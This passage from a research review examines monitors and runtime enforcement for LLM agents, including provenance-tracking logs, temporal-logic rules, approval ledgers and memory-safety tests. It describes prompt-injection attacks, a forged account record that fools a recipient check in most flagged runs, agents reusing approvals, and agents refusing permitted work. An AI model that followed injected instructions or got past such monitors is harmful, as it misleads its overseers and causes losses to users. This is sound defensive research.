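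The rules did worse on R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records. They flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the harm in R-Judge is in what the agent writes, such as private information or bad advice, which a rule about types of action can't detect.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, typically one tool call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at the harmful call itself, which is early enough only if the monitor can block the call. The 52.4% figure probably overstates early detection, because the rules respond to any risky type of action. An early alarm may have been triggered by a payment the user requested, with the attacker's payment coming later. On STAC, only 11.8% of chains triggered an alarm before the harmful call.

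### Why rules about history became rules about action types

The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so every risky action breaks an obligation, and the verdict depends only on the type of the current action. A keyword filter with no memory would have given the same verdicts as MonPoly, even though MonPoly was evaluating a formula about past events. The recall of 70.1% is therefore not evidence that keeping history helps.

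Better parsing would not recover the approvals. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone, so nobody is there to approve anything. STAC has an average of 2.6 user messages per chain. The researchers searched the text of these messages and found language granting permission in 39 of the 483 chains, but it came before the harmful call in only three.

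For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers and must get the customer's approval before changing a booking or an order. The customer gave approval before such a change in 52.5% of the runs, so approvals are easy to find in logs where the agent has to ask for them. But τ-bench does not label any runs as attacks, so researchers cannot use it to measure a monitor's recall. A collection that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would allow a proper test.

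None of the three attack collections records event times, so the researchers generated 1,400 traces to test rules with deadlines, such as consent that expires after 24 hours. MonPoly returned the right verdict on every trace, but the researchers had written the traces to fit the rules, so this result confirms only that the time operators work. The collections also lack session identifiers, so the replay could not test a chain that crosses sessions, like the purchasing agent's.

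Computing power was not the obstacle. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second in under 15 megabytes of memory.

### Checking where a recipient came from

The traces do often record who received a payment or an email, so the researchers could run one real test of a rule that uses history. They replaced the general payment rule with the relational rule described earlier, which flags only transfers to accounts missing from past transactions. On the banking runs, false positives fell from 11 of 25 benign runs to 6, while recall on successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. (These figures are for the payment rule alone, so they differ from the banking results for all five rules.) Flags were 1.8 times as common in successful attacks as in benign runs under the general rule, and 2.9 times as common under the relational rule.

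A similar rule for emails flags recipients who aren't in the user's contacts. It lowered false positives from 15.2% to 10.9%, but also lowered recall from 42.5% to 39.2%.

Twenty-five benign runs are too few for a firm conclusion, so the researchers pooled benign banking runs from all the models in AgentDojo. Of these 700 runs, the narrower rule cleared 75 that the general rule would have flagged. The difference is extremely significant statistically, but that overstates the strength of the evidence, because the narrower rule can only remove alarms and the 700 runs repeat a small set of tasks with different models. The more useful finding is that, on these tasks, using a little history removed nearly half of the payment rule's false alarms but lost about a ninth of its detections.

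### Forged provenance

The recipient check accepted any text laid out like an account record as genuine, so an attacker who could place text in front of the agent could fake a record. Kekatos and colleagues added one line in that layout to each flagged run, naming the attacker's account as a past sender or recipient, and ran the check again. The check then passed 379 of the 403 banking attacks it had flagged, or 94%. For emails, the share was 99%. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the check did not read it as a record.

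The repair ties each piece of provenance to the request that produced it, so an account counts as known only if it appears in the answer to a lookup the agent made. A forged record inside an email no longer counts because it doesn't answer any lookup. With this change, the planted line reversed none of the verdicts, and recall and false positives stayed the same.

The weak and repaired checks give identical results on clean logs, so a developer who tests only on those logs would have no reason to prefer the repaired one, even though a single line of text defeats the weak one almost every time.

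The repair held against the forgeries the researchers tried, but they note that it would fail against an attacker who can fake a matching lookup or who controls the tool that answers it. It would also fail for the purchasing agent if the monitor treated the agent's memory as a trusted source. On Thursday, the agent looks up the supplier's account in its own memory and gets the thief's number, so the repaired check would pass the payment. The researchers also propose trusting only contacts that existed before the session began, but that would not help here because Monday's note existed before Thursday's session. The rule has to specify which lookups to trust, and these should include the bank's list of past payments but not the agent's own notes.

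### Finding the step that caused a failure

After an alarm, investigators also use logs to work out which step went wrong, a task called failure attribution. Shah and Kathrotia cite two benchmarks where this proved difficult. On Who&When, a collection of failure logs from multi-agent systems, the best of three initial methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. Long-context language models also did poorly at locating errors on TRAIL, which contains traces with errors marked by people. A later method, DeFA, outperformed the other methods tested on Who&When by building a graph of the dependencies between events and tracing the failure backwards through it.

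Part of the difficulty is that the original error often occurs well before the visible damage. One study, which Shah and Kathrotia also cite, examined security patches that passed their tests but left the software vulnerable. The first mistake was rarely in the edit itself, and judges agreed least about its location when the trace kept only the final file. Someone investigating the purchasing agent would have the same problem if the log contained only Thursday's payment.

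Methods such as DeFA have to infer the links between events, whereas Shah and Kathrotia have the harness record each link as it arises.

### Recording what moves through the harness

Their design places a checkpoint at each of the eight transfers by which a harness moves content among an agent's stores.

| Transfer | What happens | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result or web page enters the context | Its source, trust level and sensitivity |
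| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories | Fingerprints of each item, and which rules software enforces |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older turns | Restrictions and identifiers kept or dropped |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note | The passages it came from and any check of its content |
| Consolidation | The harness merges memories | The original entries and the authority behind them |
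| Action | The harness runs a tool call | The origin of its inputs, the approval, and how often that approval has been used |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Which stores it restored, and which outside effects remain |
| Delegation | A sub-agent receives a task | The permissions passed on and the result returned |

The harness can mishandle content at these points by admitting it unchecked, losing part of it in a rewrite, or restoring an earlier state incompletely. A less obvious kind of incomplete restoration lets the agent reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves one payment of $6,200, the agent pays, and the harness then crashes and returns to the point just before the payment. If the approval still looks unused, the agent can pay again. Keeping the count of how often an approval has been used outside the restored state prevents this.

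All eight kinds of record share a format. Each record gives the time, the session, the type of transfer, who or what acted, and under which permission. It identifies each piece of input and output content and labels how far to trust it and how sensitive it is. It also lists the checks that the harness ran and their results. The record links to the full texts, which are kept in a separate store with restricted access.

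The records form a hash chain. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes even slightly, so altering or removing an old record breaks the chain at that point. Someone who could rewrite the entire store could also recompute all the hashes, so Shah and Kathrotia keep the store where the agent cannot write to it, and assume that neither the harness nor the operator is compromised.

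For the purchasing agent, the record of Thursday's payment would point to the saved note, and the note's record would point to Monday's web page and its low trust label. The harness could hold the payment based on these links between passages, which operating-system logs lack.

Trust labels can still become too broad. If a summary of 50 turns takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one web page makes the whole summary untrusted, and the harness may then hold every action that relies on it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately, or replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of rewriting them.

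### A failure in five steps

Shah and Kathrotia use a five-step chain to show how the records fit together. First, an agent reads a web page that contains an instruction aimed at the model. The page is long, so the harness compacts the context, and the summary omits a restriction the user had set. Next, the agent saves content from the page to memory. In a later session, the harness loads that memory into the prompt, and the agent takes an action the user had forbidden. Finally, the operator's harness restores the files to their earlier state, but the server that runs the model keeps the session's cache.

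This cache, known as the KV cache, holds the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, so the model doesn't have to repeat them. If the server keeps the cache after a rollback, text that the harness has deleted from the prompt can still affect the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which this leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25.

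An auditor would start from the record of the forbidden action and trace it back to the memory entry, then to the web page. The compaction record lists the restriction among the dropped items, which explains why the agent no longer had it in context. The rollback record shows that the files were restored without a fresh cache, so the problem could recur. A log of tool calls alone would include the visit to the page and the forbidden action, but not the lost restriction or the leftover cache.

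### The test on 240 runs

To test the design, Shah and Kathrotia wrote a version of it in Python and ran 120 benign and 120 faulty runs. The benign runs included approved sensitive actions, compactions, merged memories, delegations and clean rollbacks, so a monitor could not succeed just by flagging anything unusual. The faulty runs covered six kinds of fault, with 20 runs each:

- an injected instruction with forged provenance
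- a restriction lost in compaction
- a merged memory that claims more authority than its source had
- an approval reused after a rollback
- a rollback that leaves the server's cache in place
- a sub-agent that exceeds its permissions or passes on untrusted content

They compared their records with two simpler logs. One used the standard format of OpenTelemetry, an open project for recording what software does. Each "span" in that format describes one operation, such as a call to a model. The other log recorded only tool calls.

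| Log | Recall | False positive rate | Faulty runs with the cause correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lifecycle spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard spans led to false alarms in 42 of the 120 benign runs because they contained no lasting record of approvals, so the monitor could not distinguish approved sensitive actions from unapproved ones. Kekatos and colleagues found the same weakness in AgentDojo. With the tool-call log, the monitor avoided false alarms but missed reused approvals, leftover caches and untrusted content that passed through memory.

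These gaps are in the standard format's fields, and operators can still use OpenTelemetry. Shah and Kathrotia note that a harness could send their records through existing tracing software as additional spans.

Most of the improvement came from fixed checks, such as comparing identifiers before and after a compaction. These checks missed 10 faulty runs, in which paraphrasing in the summary had removed a restriction but kept every identifier. Adding a language model to compare the meaning of the restrictions reduced the misses to two.

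The researchers also removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered for finding the cause. Removing the links between pieces of content lowered the share of causes located from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the records of approvals and caches lowered it to 65.0%, and removing the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite lowered it to 83.3%. The links therefore mattered most, which fits DeFA's success with dependency graphs on Who&When. The results can't otherwise be compared with Who&When's 14.2%, because Who&When's logs contain other kinds of failure and none of the transfer data.

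The main weakness of this test is that the same two people designed the faults and the records. If a fault reuses an approval and the record counts each approval's uses, a detector is very likely to catch the fault. The result shows that the records are sufficient for detecting these six kinds of fault, but the test does not measure how often real agents fail in these ways or how many real failures would fit none of the six.

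The overall recall also depends on the equal split between failure types. If an operator's failures were mostly paraphrased restrictions, recall would be closer to the 8 out of 10 that the model-based check achieved on those runs, and the fixed checks alone would catch almost none. Shah and Kathrotia say that the model-based check's cost and recall on real failures remain unmeasured.

The monitor raised no false alarms in 120 benign runs, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, by the usual 95% bound. At that rate, it would raise up to 2,500 false alerts in 100,000 sessions. This bound also assumes that the benign runs resemble an operator's real work, and the researchers constructed them for the test.

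The fixed checks add little delay or storage. The median delay was at most 22 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers and 82 for the eighth, compaction. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte, not counting the full texts and screenshots. The design leaves two problems unsolved. An attacker might steer the agent to a channel that the harness does not log, or flood the log with events.

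### Project Quarry

Some vendors are building rules for sequences of actions into products. On 28 October 2026, the networking company Cisco open-sourced Project Quarry. Townsend's *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes it as a rule language for attacks that emerge only across sequences of benign actions. According to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, Quarry is modelled on Snort and YARA, two long-established tools that security teams use to write and share patterns for suspicious network traffic and files.

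*ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* (Antipov, 2026) explains how Quarry's rules work. Classifiers and language models check text for suspicious instructions, while ordinary code matches commands and strings and checks the order of operations. One rule matches when an agent opens a credentials file and then contacts an external server. When a rule matches, Quarry returns the operations and passages that triggered it, so an analyst can check the result. Quarry does not block anything itself, but other software can use its findings to raise an alert or hold an action. It can scan saved logs as well as running agents.

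The credentials rule has the same form and the same weakness as Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file. Programs usually read a credential to log in to a server, often an external one. Without a list of the servers each credential belongs to, the rule would flag a lot of legitimate work, much as the five obligations did in banking.

Cisco says that Quarry already runs in its commercial product AI Defense, according to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*, a directory of security tools. This doesn't show how accurate Quarry is, and Antipov reports no recall or false positive rate. Cisco's engineers also marked the points where a rule might have raised an alarm in the published timeline of a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cisco had not run Quarry on the real logs.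 The engineers already knew how the attack ended when they chose those points, and a timeline leaves out most of the harmless activity that could have set off the same rules.

A shared rule language could still help, because security teams could test and correct each other's rules. Any one set of rules would probably catch more attacks in some cases than in others. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of temporal-logic monitors in which the same rules covered many of the attacks on some models and few on others, depending on whether the attacks followed a few recurring patterns. Goodtech describes Quarry as analysing complete sessions, so a rule would also have to run on Monday's and Thursday's traces together to connect the purchasing agent's web page with the payment.

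## Experiments on restricting an agent's actions while it runs

Researchers cannot replay old logs to find out what an agent does after its harness refuses a call. The agent might ask the user for permission, or give up on a task it could have finished safely. Several groups have therefore placed enforcement software between live agents and their tools, and measured how many forbidden actions got through and how many tasks the agents still completed. Many of these tests use the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, which come with a written company policy.

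### From a proposed call to a verdict

The harness intercepts a tool call before it runs. It reads the tool's name and arguments and looks up any facts the policy needs, such as who owns an order. It then provisionally adds the call to the trace and tests whether the trace still satisfies the policy. If it does, the harness runs the call. If not, the harness refuses the call and removes it from the trace, so that it does not count as something the agent did.

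*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system in which each rule specifies how the harness responds to a call that breaks it. The harness can block the call, replace it with a safer one, or pass it to a person. It then sends the model a short message that identifies the rule and, where possible, the step the model should take first.

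A call that waits for a person's approval needs another check before it runs, because prices and permissions can change in the meantime. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the version of every fact and permission used in the original check and withholds the call if any of them has changed. The approval must also cover exactly what will run. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its first implementation verified only a description of the approved action, so someone could swap in a different command after the approval.

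### Rules for single calls: AgentSpec and Progent

A rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, a set of conditions and an enforcement action. For the purchasing agent, a call to the payment tool could trigger a rule that checks whether the amount is above 10,000 dollars and, if so, refuses the call. According to Shah and Kathrotia, Progent uses a language model to draft and update rules about tool names and arguments, and ordinary code to apply them. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, detects any update that would widen the agent's permissions, and the harness then asks for approval.

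Wang and colleagues compared both systems with their own on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, using three models released in 2026. The table pools their results over all 492 runs. An unsafe change is one that violates the policy or lacks the user's authorization.

| Enforcement | Tasks completed | Completed with no unsafe change | Tasks with an unsafe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, policy in the prompt only | 74.4% | 68.3% | 15.2% |
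| AgentSpec | 73.4% | 71.7% | 8.3% |
| Progent | 59.1% | 54.9% | 9.1% |
| Authorization Closure Graph | 77.0% | 76.8% | 1.6% |

AgentSpec nearly halved the number of unsafe tasks with almost no loss of completed work overall, although one model's success rate on airline tasks fell from 54% to 44%. Progent reduced completed work almost entirely in retail, where it prevented 14 unsafe tasks but the agents completed 74 fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues set up these competing systems themselves, so the results may depend as much on the rules they used as on AgentSpec and Progent. Two AI reviewers judged which changes were unsafe, and a person settled their disagreements.

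### Checking the order of calls during generation: Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing a tool call. A typical rule requires the agent to identify a customer before it opens an order.

Agent-C has an open-weight model generate the tool's name and then each argument, and checks each argument's type. It then translates the rules, the trace and the finished call into logical formulas and gives them to a solver. If the solver finds that the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name, and the model tries again from there. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C requests a whole new call. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error for the model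 to read on its next turn.

The solver tests whether some continuation of the trace could still satisfy every rule, so an agent may open a file that it has to close later. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the run in an error state.

| Tasks and model | Enforcement | Runs that obeyed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
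| | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | None | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| | AgentSpec | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 35.8% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

Agent-C also stopped every attack in 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the simulated customer asked for something forbidden. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out five of the 17 harmful retail requests. The checks raised the average time per task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

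The 100% compliance rate follows largely from Agent-C's design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules, it still satisfies them after adding any call that Agent-C returns. The experiment confirms that the software works as the proof describes. But compliance doesn't measure whether an agent completes its tasks, since an agent that did nothing would also obey the policy every time. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B still failed to complete nearly half of the retail tasks.

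The guarantee also depends on the developers translating the policy correctly and on the lookups returning true facts. It covers only tool calls, so the agent could still give a customer false information in its reply. Approvals are also a weak point, as they were in the STAC logs. The researchers gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record a customer's consent, but the model can call it when the customer hasn't agreed. An operator could avoid this by letting only the approval screen record consent.

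### Assume-guarantee contracts: ContrAgent

Some rules make sense only if other systems work correctly. A contract in ContrAgent therefore has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, the assumption might be that the policy service returns valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent never exceeds them. If the service fails, ContrAgent reports a broken assumption, so an investigator knows to examine the service first.

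ContrAgent turns each contract into a small state machine that advances one step per event. It stores only the unmet requirements and counters for quantities such as the number of refunds, so the computation needed for each check does not grow with the length of the trace. It also handles duties that have no deadline. If a refund requires a later confirmation message, the contract stays open until the agent sends one. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the message never comes.

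Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Company procedure permits some tasks and forbids others.

| Enforcement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no procedure given | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
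| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

SOPBench provides its procedures as explicit graphs of conditions, so they are unusually easy to translate into contracts. The result is strong evidence that code can enforce a clear procedure with less disruption than a second model would, but it provides little evidence about vague ones.

### Predicting unsafe futures: ProbGuard

The systems above intervene when a call would break a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates whether the agent is heading towards an unsafe state. Experts choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs moved from each state to each other state. It adds one to the count for every possible move so that moves absent from the recordings do not get a probability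 of zero.

Suppose the purchasing agent holds an unverified account number. In recorded runs, an agent in this state next paid in 20% of cases, verified the number in 50%, and did unrelated work in the other 30%, which left it in the same state. The chance that it pays before verifying is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%, so the chance of staying safe is about 71%. A monitor that requires a 70% chance of staying safe would let the agent continue, while one that requires 90% would intervene now.

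Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on an agent doing simulated household tasks. Without monitoring, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. When ProbGuard halted the agent at the 90% threshold, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks. When ProbGuard instead added a warning to the prompt at the same threshold, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks.

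They also tested predictions on a simulated self-driving system that does not use a language model. The longest warning came almost 39 seconds before a collision, but the threshold that produced it also flagged every safe drive. At the only threshold with no false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and about 16 seconds before a collision.

ProbGuard's probabilities are rough, because Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from 30 recorded runs, and by their own analysis a modest statistical guarantee requires at least 185. ProbGuard also predicts from the current state alone. If the conditions chosen to define a state do not include where an account number came from, the purchasing agent is in the same state whether it has the thief's number or the supplier's, and recording more runs would not fix this.

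### Labels that follow the data: FIDES

Information-flow systems decide whether a call may run by checking an integrity label for trust and a confidentiality label for sensitivity, like the labels in Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records. A value made from several inputs takes the lowest trust and the highest sensitivity among them. Shah and Kathrotia describe FIDES as tracking both labels through messages, tool arguments and tool outputs, and checking them before each call. A rule could then require a trusted account number for every payment. It would block a payment to the account number from Monday's web page, even though the supplier's name is trusted because the employee typed it.

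As with summaries, the labels can become too broad, because a strict system must treat everything the agent writes after reading an untrusted page as untrusted. FIDES can store a tool's output in a variable and give the model only a reference to it. The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading the text, so instructions hidden in the text cannot influence the model. This does not help with tasks that require the model to read the text. Another system, RTBAS, uses models to estimate which inputs a tool call depends on. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which RTBAS prevented every targeted attack in AgentDojo with a small loss of completed work.

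ContrAgent uses a cruder version based on string matching. It treats any recipient that appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request as untrusted, and blocks actions aimed at that recipient unless the task calls for them. On recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, this cut successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and added 0.8% false positives. However, Xiao and colleagues took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which no operator would have. String matching also fails when the model rewrites a value, a case that labels can handle if the harness keeps them attached to the rewritten value.

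### One policy, two sessions

Agent-C's rule language can express a policy for the purchasing agent in one statement:

```
Before(pay(supplier = s, account = a),
       state(paid_before(s, a)) == false,
       account_confirmed(supplier = s2, account = a2),
       s2 == s && a2 == a)
```

Before the agent pays a supplier into an account the company has never used for that supplier, the rule requires the trace to contain a confirmation of the same supplier and account. The `paid_before` lookup searches the bank's records. Only the approval screen can create an `account_confirmed` entry, after an employee has phoned the supplier.

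| Day | Step | What the harness finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Agent reads the web page | The rule covers only payments | Allowed |
| Monday | Agent saves the account number | The rule covers only payments | Allowed |
| Thursday | Agent reads its note in a new session | The rule covers only payments | Allowed |
| Thursday | Agent proposes the $6,200 payment | No past payment to this account and no confirmation | Held |
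| Thursday | Employee phones the supplier and rejects the account | Still no confirmation | Blocked |

The policy stops the theft even though Agent-C starts every run with an empty trace. The bank's records last from one session to the next, and a missing confirmation is enough to hold the payment.

If an employee confirms a real change of account on Monday, Thursday's trace still starts empty, so the harness requires confirmation again. That wastes a phone call but loses no money. A rule such as "never pay an account number that came from a web page" would be more dangerous. Thursday's trace contains no visit to a web page, so the harness would allow the payment to the thief. When a harness loses its history, rules that require earlier evidence can block legitimate actions, while rules that forbid an action after a suspicious event stop working. An operator whose monitor resets between sessions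 should therefore write policies that require earlier evidence wherever possible.

### Approvals reused after a retry

Saving confirmations between sessions would avoid the second phone call, but a rollback or a lost reply can cause a saved approval to be used too many times. For example, if the bank makes the approved $6,200 payment but its reply never arrives, the agent may conclude that the payment failed and try again. A single-use approval code does not prevent this if the harness issues a new code for the new request.

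Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents repeat a call when its outcome is uncertain. Agents proposed an equivalent call in 39.8% of 10,152 trials. The rate was 58% after a lost reply and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

CapLease counts uses of the approval, not of the code. It identifies each approval by the user, the exact action and arguments, the target, and the moment of confirmation, and stores the number of permitted uses in a permanent ledger. Each use passes through three stages: "issued", "prepared" when the harness is about to make the call, and "committed" once the tool confirms it. After a crash, the harness finds the prepared entry and resends the call with the same identifying key. A bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result and does not pay again. If the bank ignores such keys, a second payment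 is still possible, because the ledger controls only what the harness sends.

In 282 test workflows, Progent let through every repeated call that carried a fresh approval code, while CapLease let through none. An ordinary server database with the same records did as well as CapLease, so the lasting record matters more than the design of the approval code. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports a similar gain: blocking rose from 77.8% to 100% once each approval could be used only once.

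The ledger still has to match differently worded calls that do the same thing. Writing rules for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls it failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%. The harness also needs accurate descriptions of its tools. When Xu and colleagues wrongly marked tools with lasting effects as read-only, 97% of their 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

### Revocation and expiry

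Users also change their minds. If the supplier grants a discount after the employee has approved the payment, the approved amount is out of date, but the confirmed account is still valid. Cancelling both would require another phone call to confirm the account, while the agent could overpay if the old amount stayed approved.

The Authorization Closure Graph, the system that did best in Wang and colleagues' comparison, records which permissions depend on which facts and instructions. When a fact or instruction changes, the harness cancels only the permissions that depend on it and asks the user only for what is missing. In one of their examples, a user has approved flights for two passengers at up to 100 dollars each, and one passenger's new date costs 120 dollars. The harness asks for a higher limit for that passenger and does not change the other booking. A user's approval cannot override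 a business rule, such as a ban on certain refunds.

To test this, Wang and colleagues changed permissions or facts just before recorded calls and allowed the harness up to four requests for missing information or approval. Their system safely resolved 91.7% of cases. A version that cancelled every permission after each change resolved 37.5%, because it ran out of requests. A version that kept using old approvals resolved 25% and took unsafe actions in 702 cases. The researchers designed these cases to exercise the graph, so the figures do not measure how often users' changes cause such problems in practice.

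CapLease turns each approval into a lease, a permission that expires at a set time and that the user can revoke earlier. If the revocation reaches the ledger before the call is prepared, the call cannot run. After that it is too late, because the request may already have reached an outside service such as a bank. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes tying leases to the current task instead of the session. A language model drafts the lease from the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool descriptions and the running environment, and ordinary code validates it before any action takes effect. A purchasing agent's lease could cover one invoice from one supplier and end when the agent has paid it. An expiry time limits how long a mistaken approval can do damage, but an agent can still pay a thief within minutes of receiving the approval.

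Of the systems in this section, only CapLease was built to keep a record of past approvals from one session to the next.

| System | What lasts into the next session | What starts again |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Rules | The context that the rules test |
| Progent | Rules, but no count of used approvals | |
| Agent-C | Rules, and facts it looks up in other systems | Trace of calls |
| ContrAgent | Contracts | History and counters |
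| ProbGuard | Learned probabilities | Current state, read afresh from the surroundings |
| FIDES | Labels, if the memory store saves them with each note | Labels in the working context |
| Authorization Closure Graph | Rules | Graph of permissions |
| CapLease | Approvals, their uses and expiry times | |

### What written policies miss and what they cost

One objection is that a policy catches only what somebody thought to write down, and the measurements support it. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs through ContrAgent, and the contracts caught 75.1% of them. Correcting the most influential fact in the logs raised this only to 75.4%, so the misses came from gaps in the contracts and not from misread events. For the model used in the live test, the contracts caught only 54.7% of that model's recorded unsafe runs. The 98% from the live test is therefore not a detection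 rate that operators should expect elsewhere.

More specific rules help a great deal. Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, whereas ContrAgent caught 87% with contracts based on R-Judge's own list of risks, and 97% of its alerts were correct. Operators don't have such a list for their agents' future failures. Writing the rules may take less work, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated τ-bench's retail policy into Agent-C's language, and with one small model the translated rules gave the same results as handwritten ones.

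The other half of the objection, that policies block useful work, applies only to some systems. Progent's retail rules and ProbGuard's halts substantially reduced task completion, but ContrAgent lowered it by only one percentage point, and agents usually completed more tasks with Agent-C than without it. The effect depends heavily on how the reason for a refusal is used. In tests by Xu and colleagues, agents safely completed 9 of 100 attacked tasks when they were blocked without an explanation, 37 when the refusal came with structured feedback, and 55 when the harness used the reason to guide a new plan. Feedback does not always help, though. In ContrAgent's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not retry after a failed call, even though it was told why the call had failed and was free to try again.

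An agent can complete less of its permitted work when the model has to enforce the rules than when software enforces them. On SOPBench tasks with one or two conditions, an agent with the procedure in its prompt completed 87% of what it was allowed to do. With ten or more conditions, it completed only 18% because it refused too often. ContrAgent's rate on those tasks was 100%.

Some written rules are not worth enforcing. The policies in τ²-bench forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of its otherwise successful runs, so a harness that blocked every violation would have interrupted almost all of those runs.

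## Experiments on memory that becomes unsafe without an attacker

An agent can follow every written policy and still become less safe as its memory fills up. This is hard to measure because the agent's work changes over the same period. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on an Enron mailbox of 1,867 messages, dated January 2000 to August 2001. Violations, such as leaking private information or making an unauthorized promise, increased over the months, but they also increased for a second assistant that had no memory. Enron was heading for collapse, so the mailbox received more emails about more sensitive matters, and any assistant would have had more chances to commit violations.

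The assistant with memory committed more violations in total. But a running total rises even when the risk is constant, so the two curves could not show whether memory was making the assistant less safe over time.

### Fixed probes and a memoryless twin

Al-Tawaha and colleagues solved this by keeping the test requests the same and varying only the memory. They reset the agent and replayed the first ℓ messages of a stream to build up its memory. They gave it 40 fixed requests, called probes, without letting it save anything from them. They repeated this at intervals of 200 messages. They also gave each probe to a twin, the same model with the same settings but no memory.

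A memory-induced violation has to meet three conditions. An AI judge finds the answer with memory unsafe, the judge finds the twin's answer safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved from memory. If both answers are unsafe, the case does not count. The memory-induced violation rate is then:

q(ℓ) = probes with a memory-induced violation after ℓ messages / all probes

If 12 of the 40 probes lead to such a violation, the rate is 0.3. The researchers chose the probes to work like a stress test, using harmless requests that had caused at least one memory design to fail in a pilot run, so operators should not expect the same rate in ordinary work. A random sample of harmless requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

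### Broad retrieval and recent-only memory

The researchers compared eight memory designs on Enron mail and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the synthetic streams, designs that search widely through old material reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. A design that keeps only recent messages stayed mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, regardless of how long the history was. Rates on Enron were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in much the same order.

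A wide search is more likely to bring up a note about the wrong patient. Designs that often retrieve summaries also tended to do worse than those that retrieve original text, because a summary can mix facts from separate cases. Generative Agents searches widely and often retrieves summaries, and its rate rose fastest on the medical stream, where the stories of 13 similar patients overlap. The eight designs differ in many other ways, so this comparison can only suggest causes. Recent-only memory also has a drawback, since a purchasing agent that used it would soon forget its suppliers' correct details.

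To test whether message order mattered, the researchers shuffled the streams, first in blocks of 50 messages and then message by message. Rates still rose with the amount of memory. The main exception was MemTree, which files memories in a tree and had much lower rates after the message-by-message shuffle. For most designs, then, the harm came from accumulated memory regardless of sequence, so a rule about the order of events would be unsuitable for detecting it.

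### Errors by the AI judge

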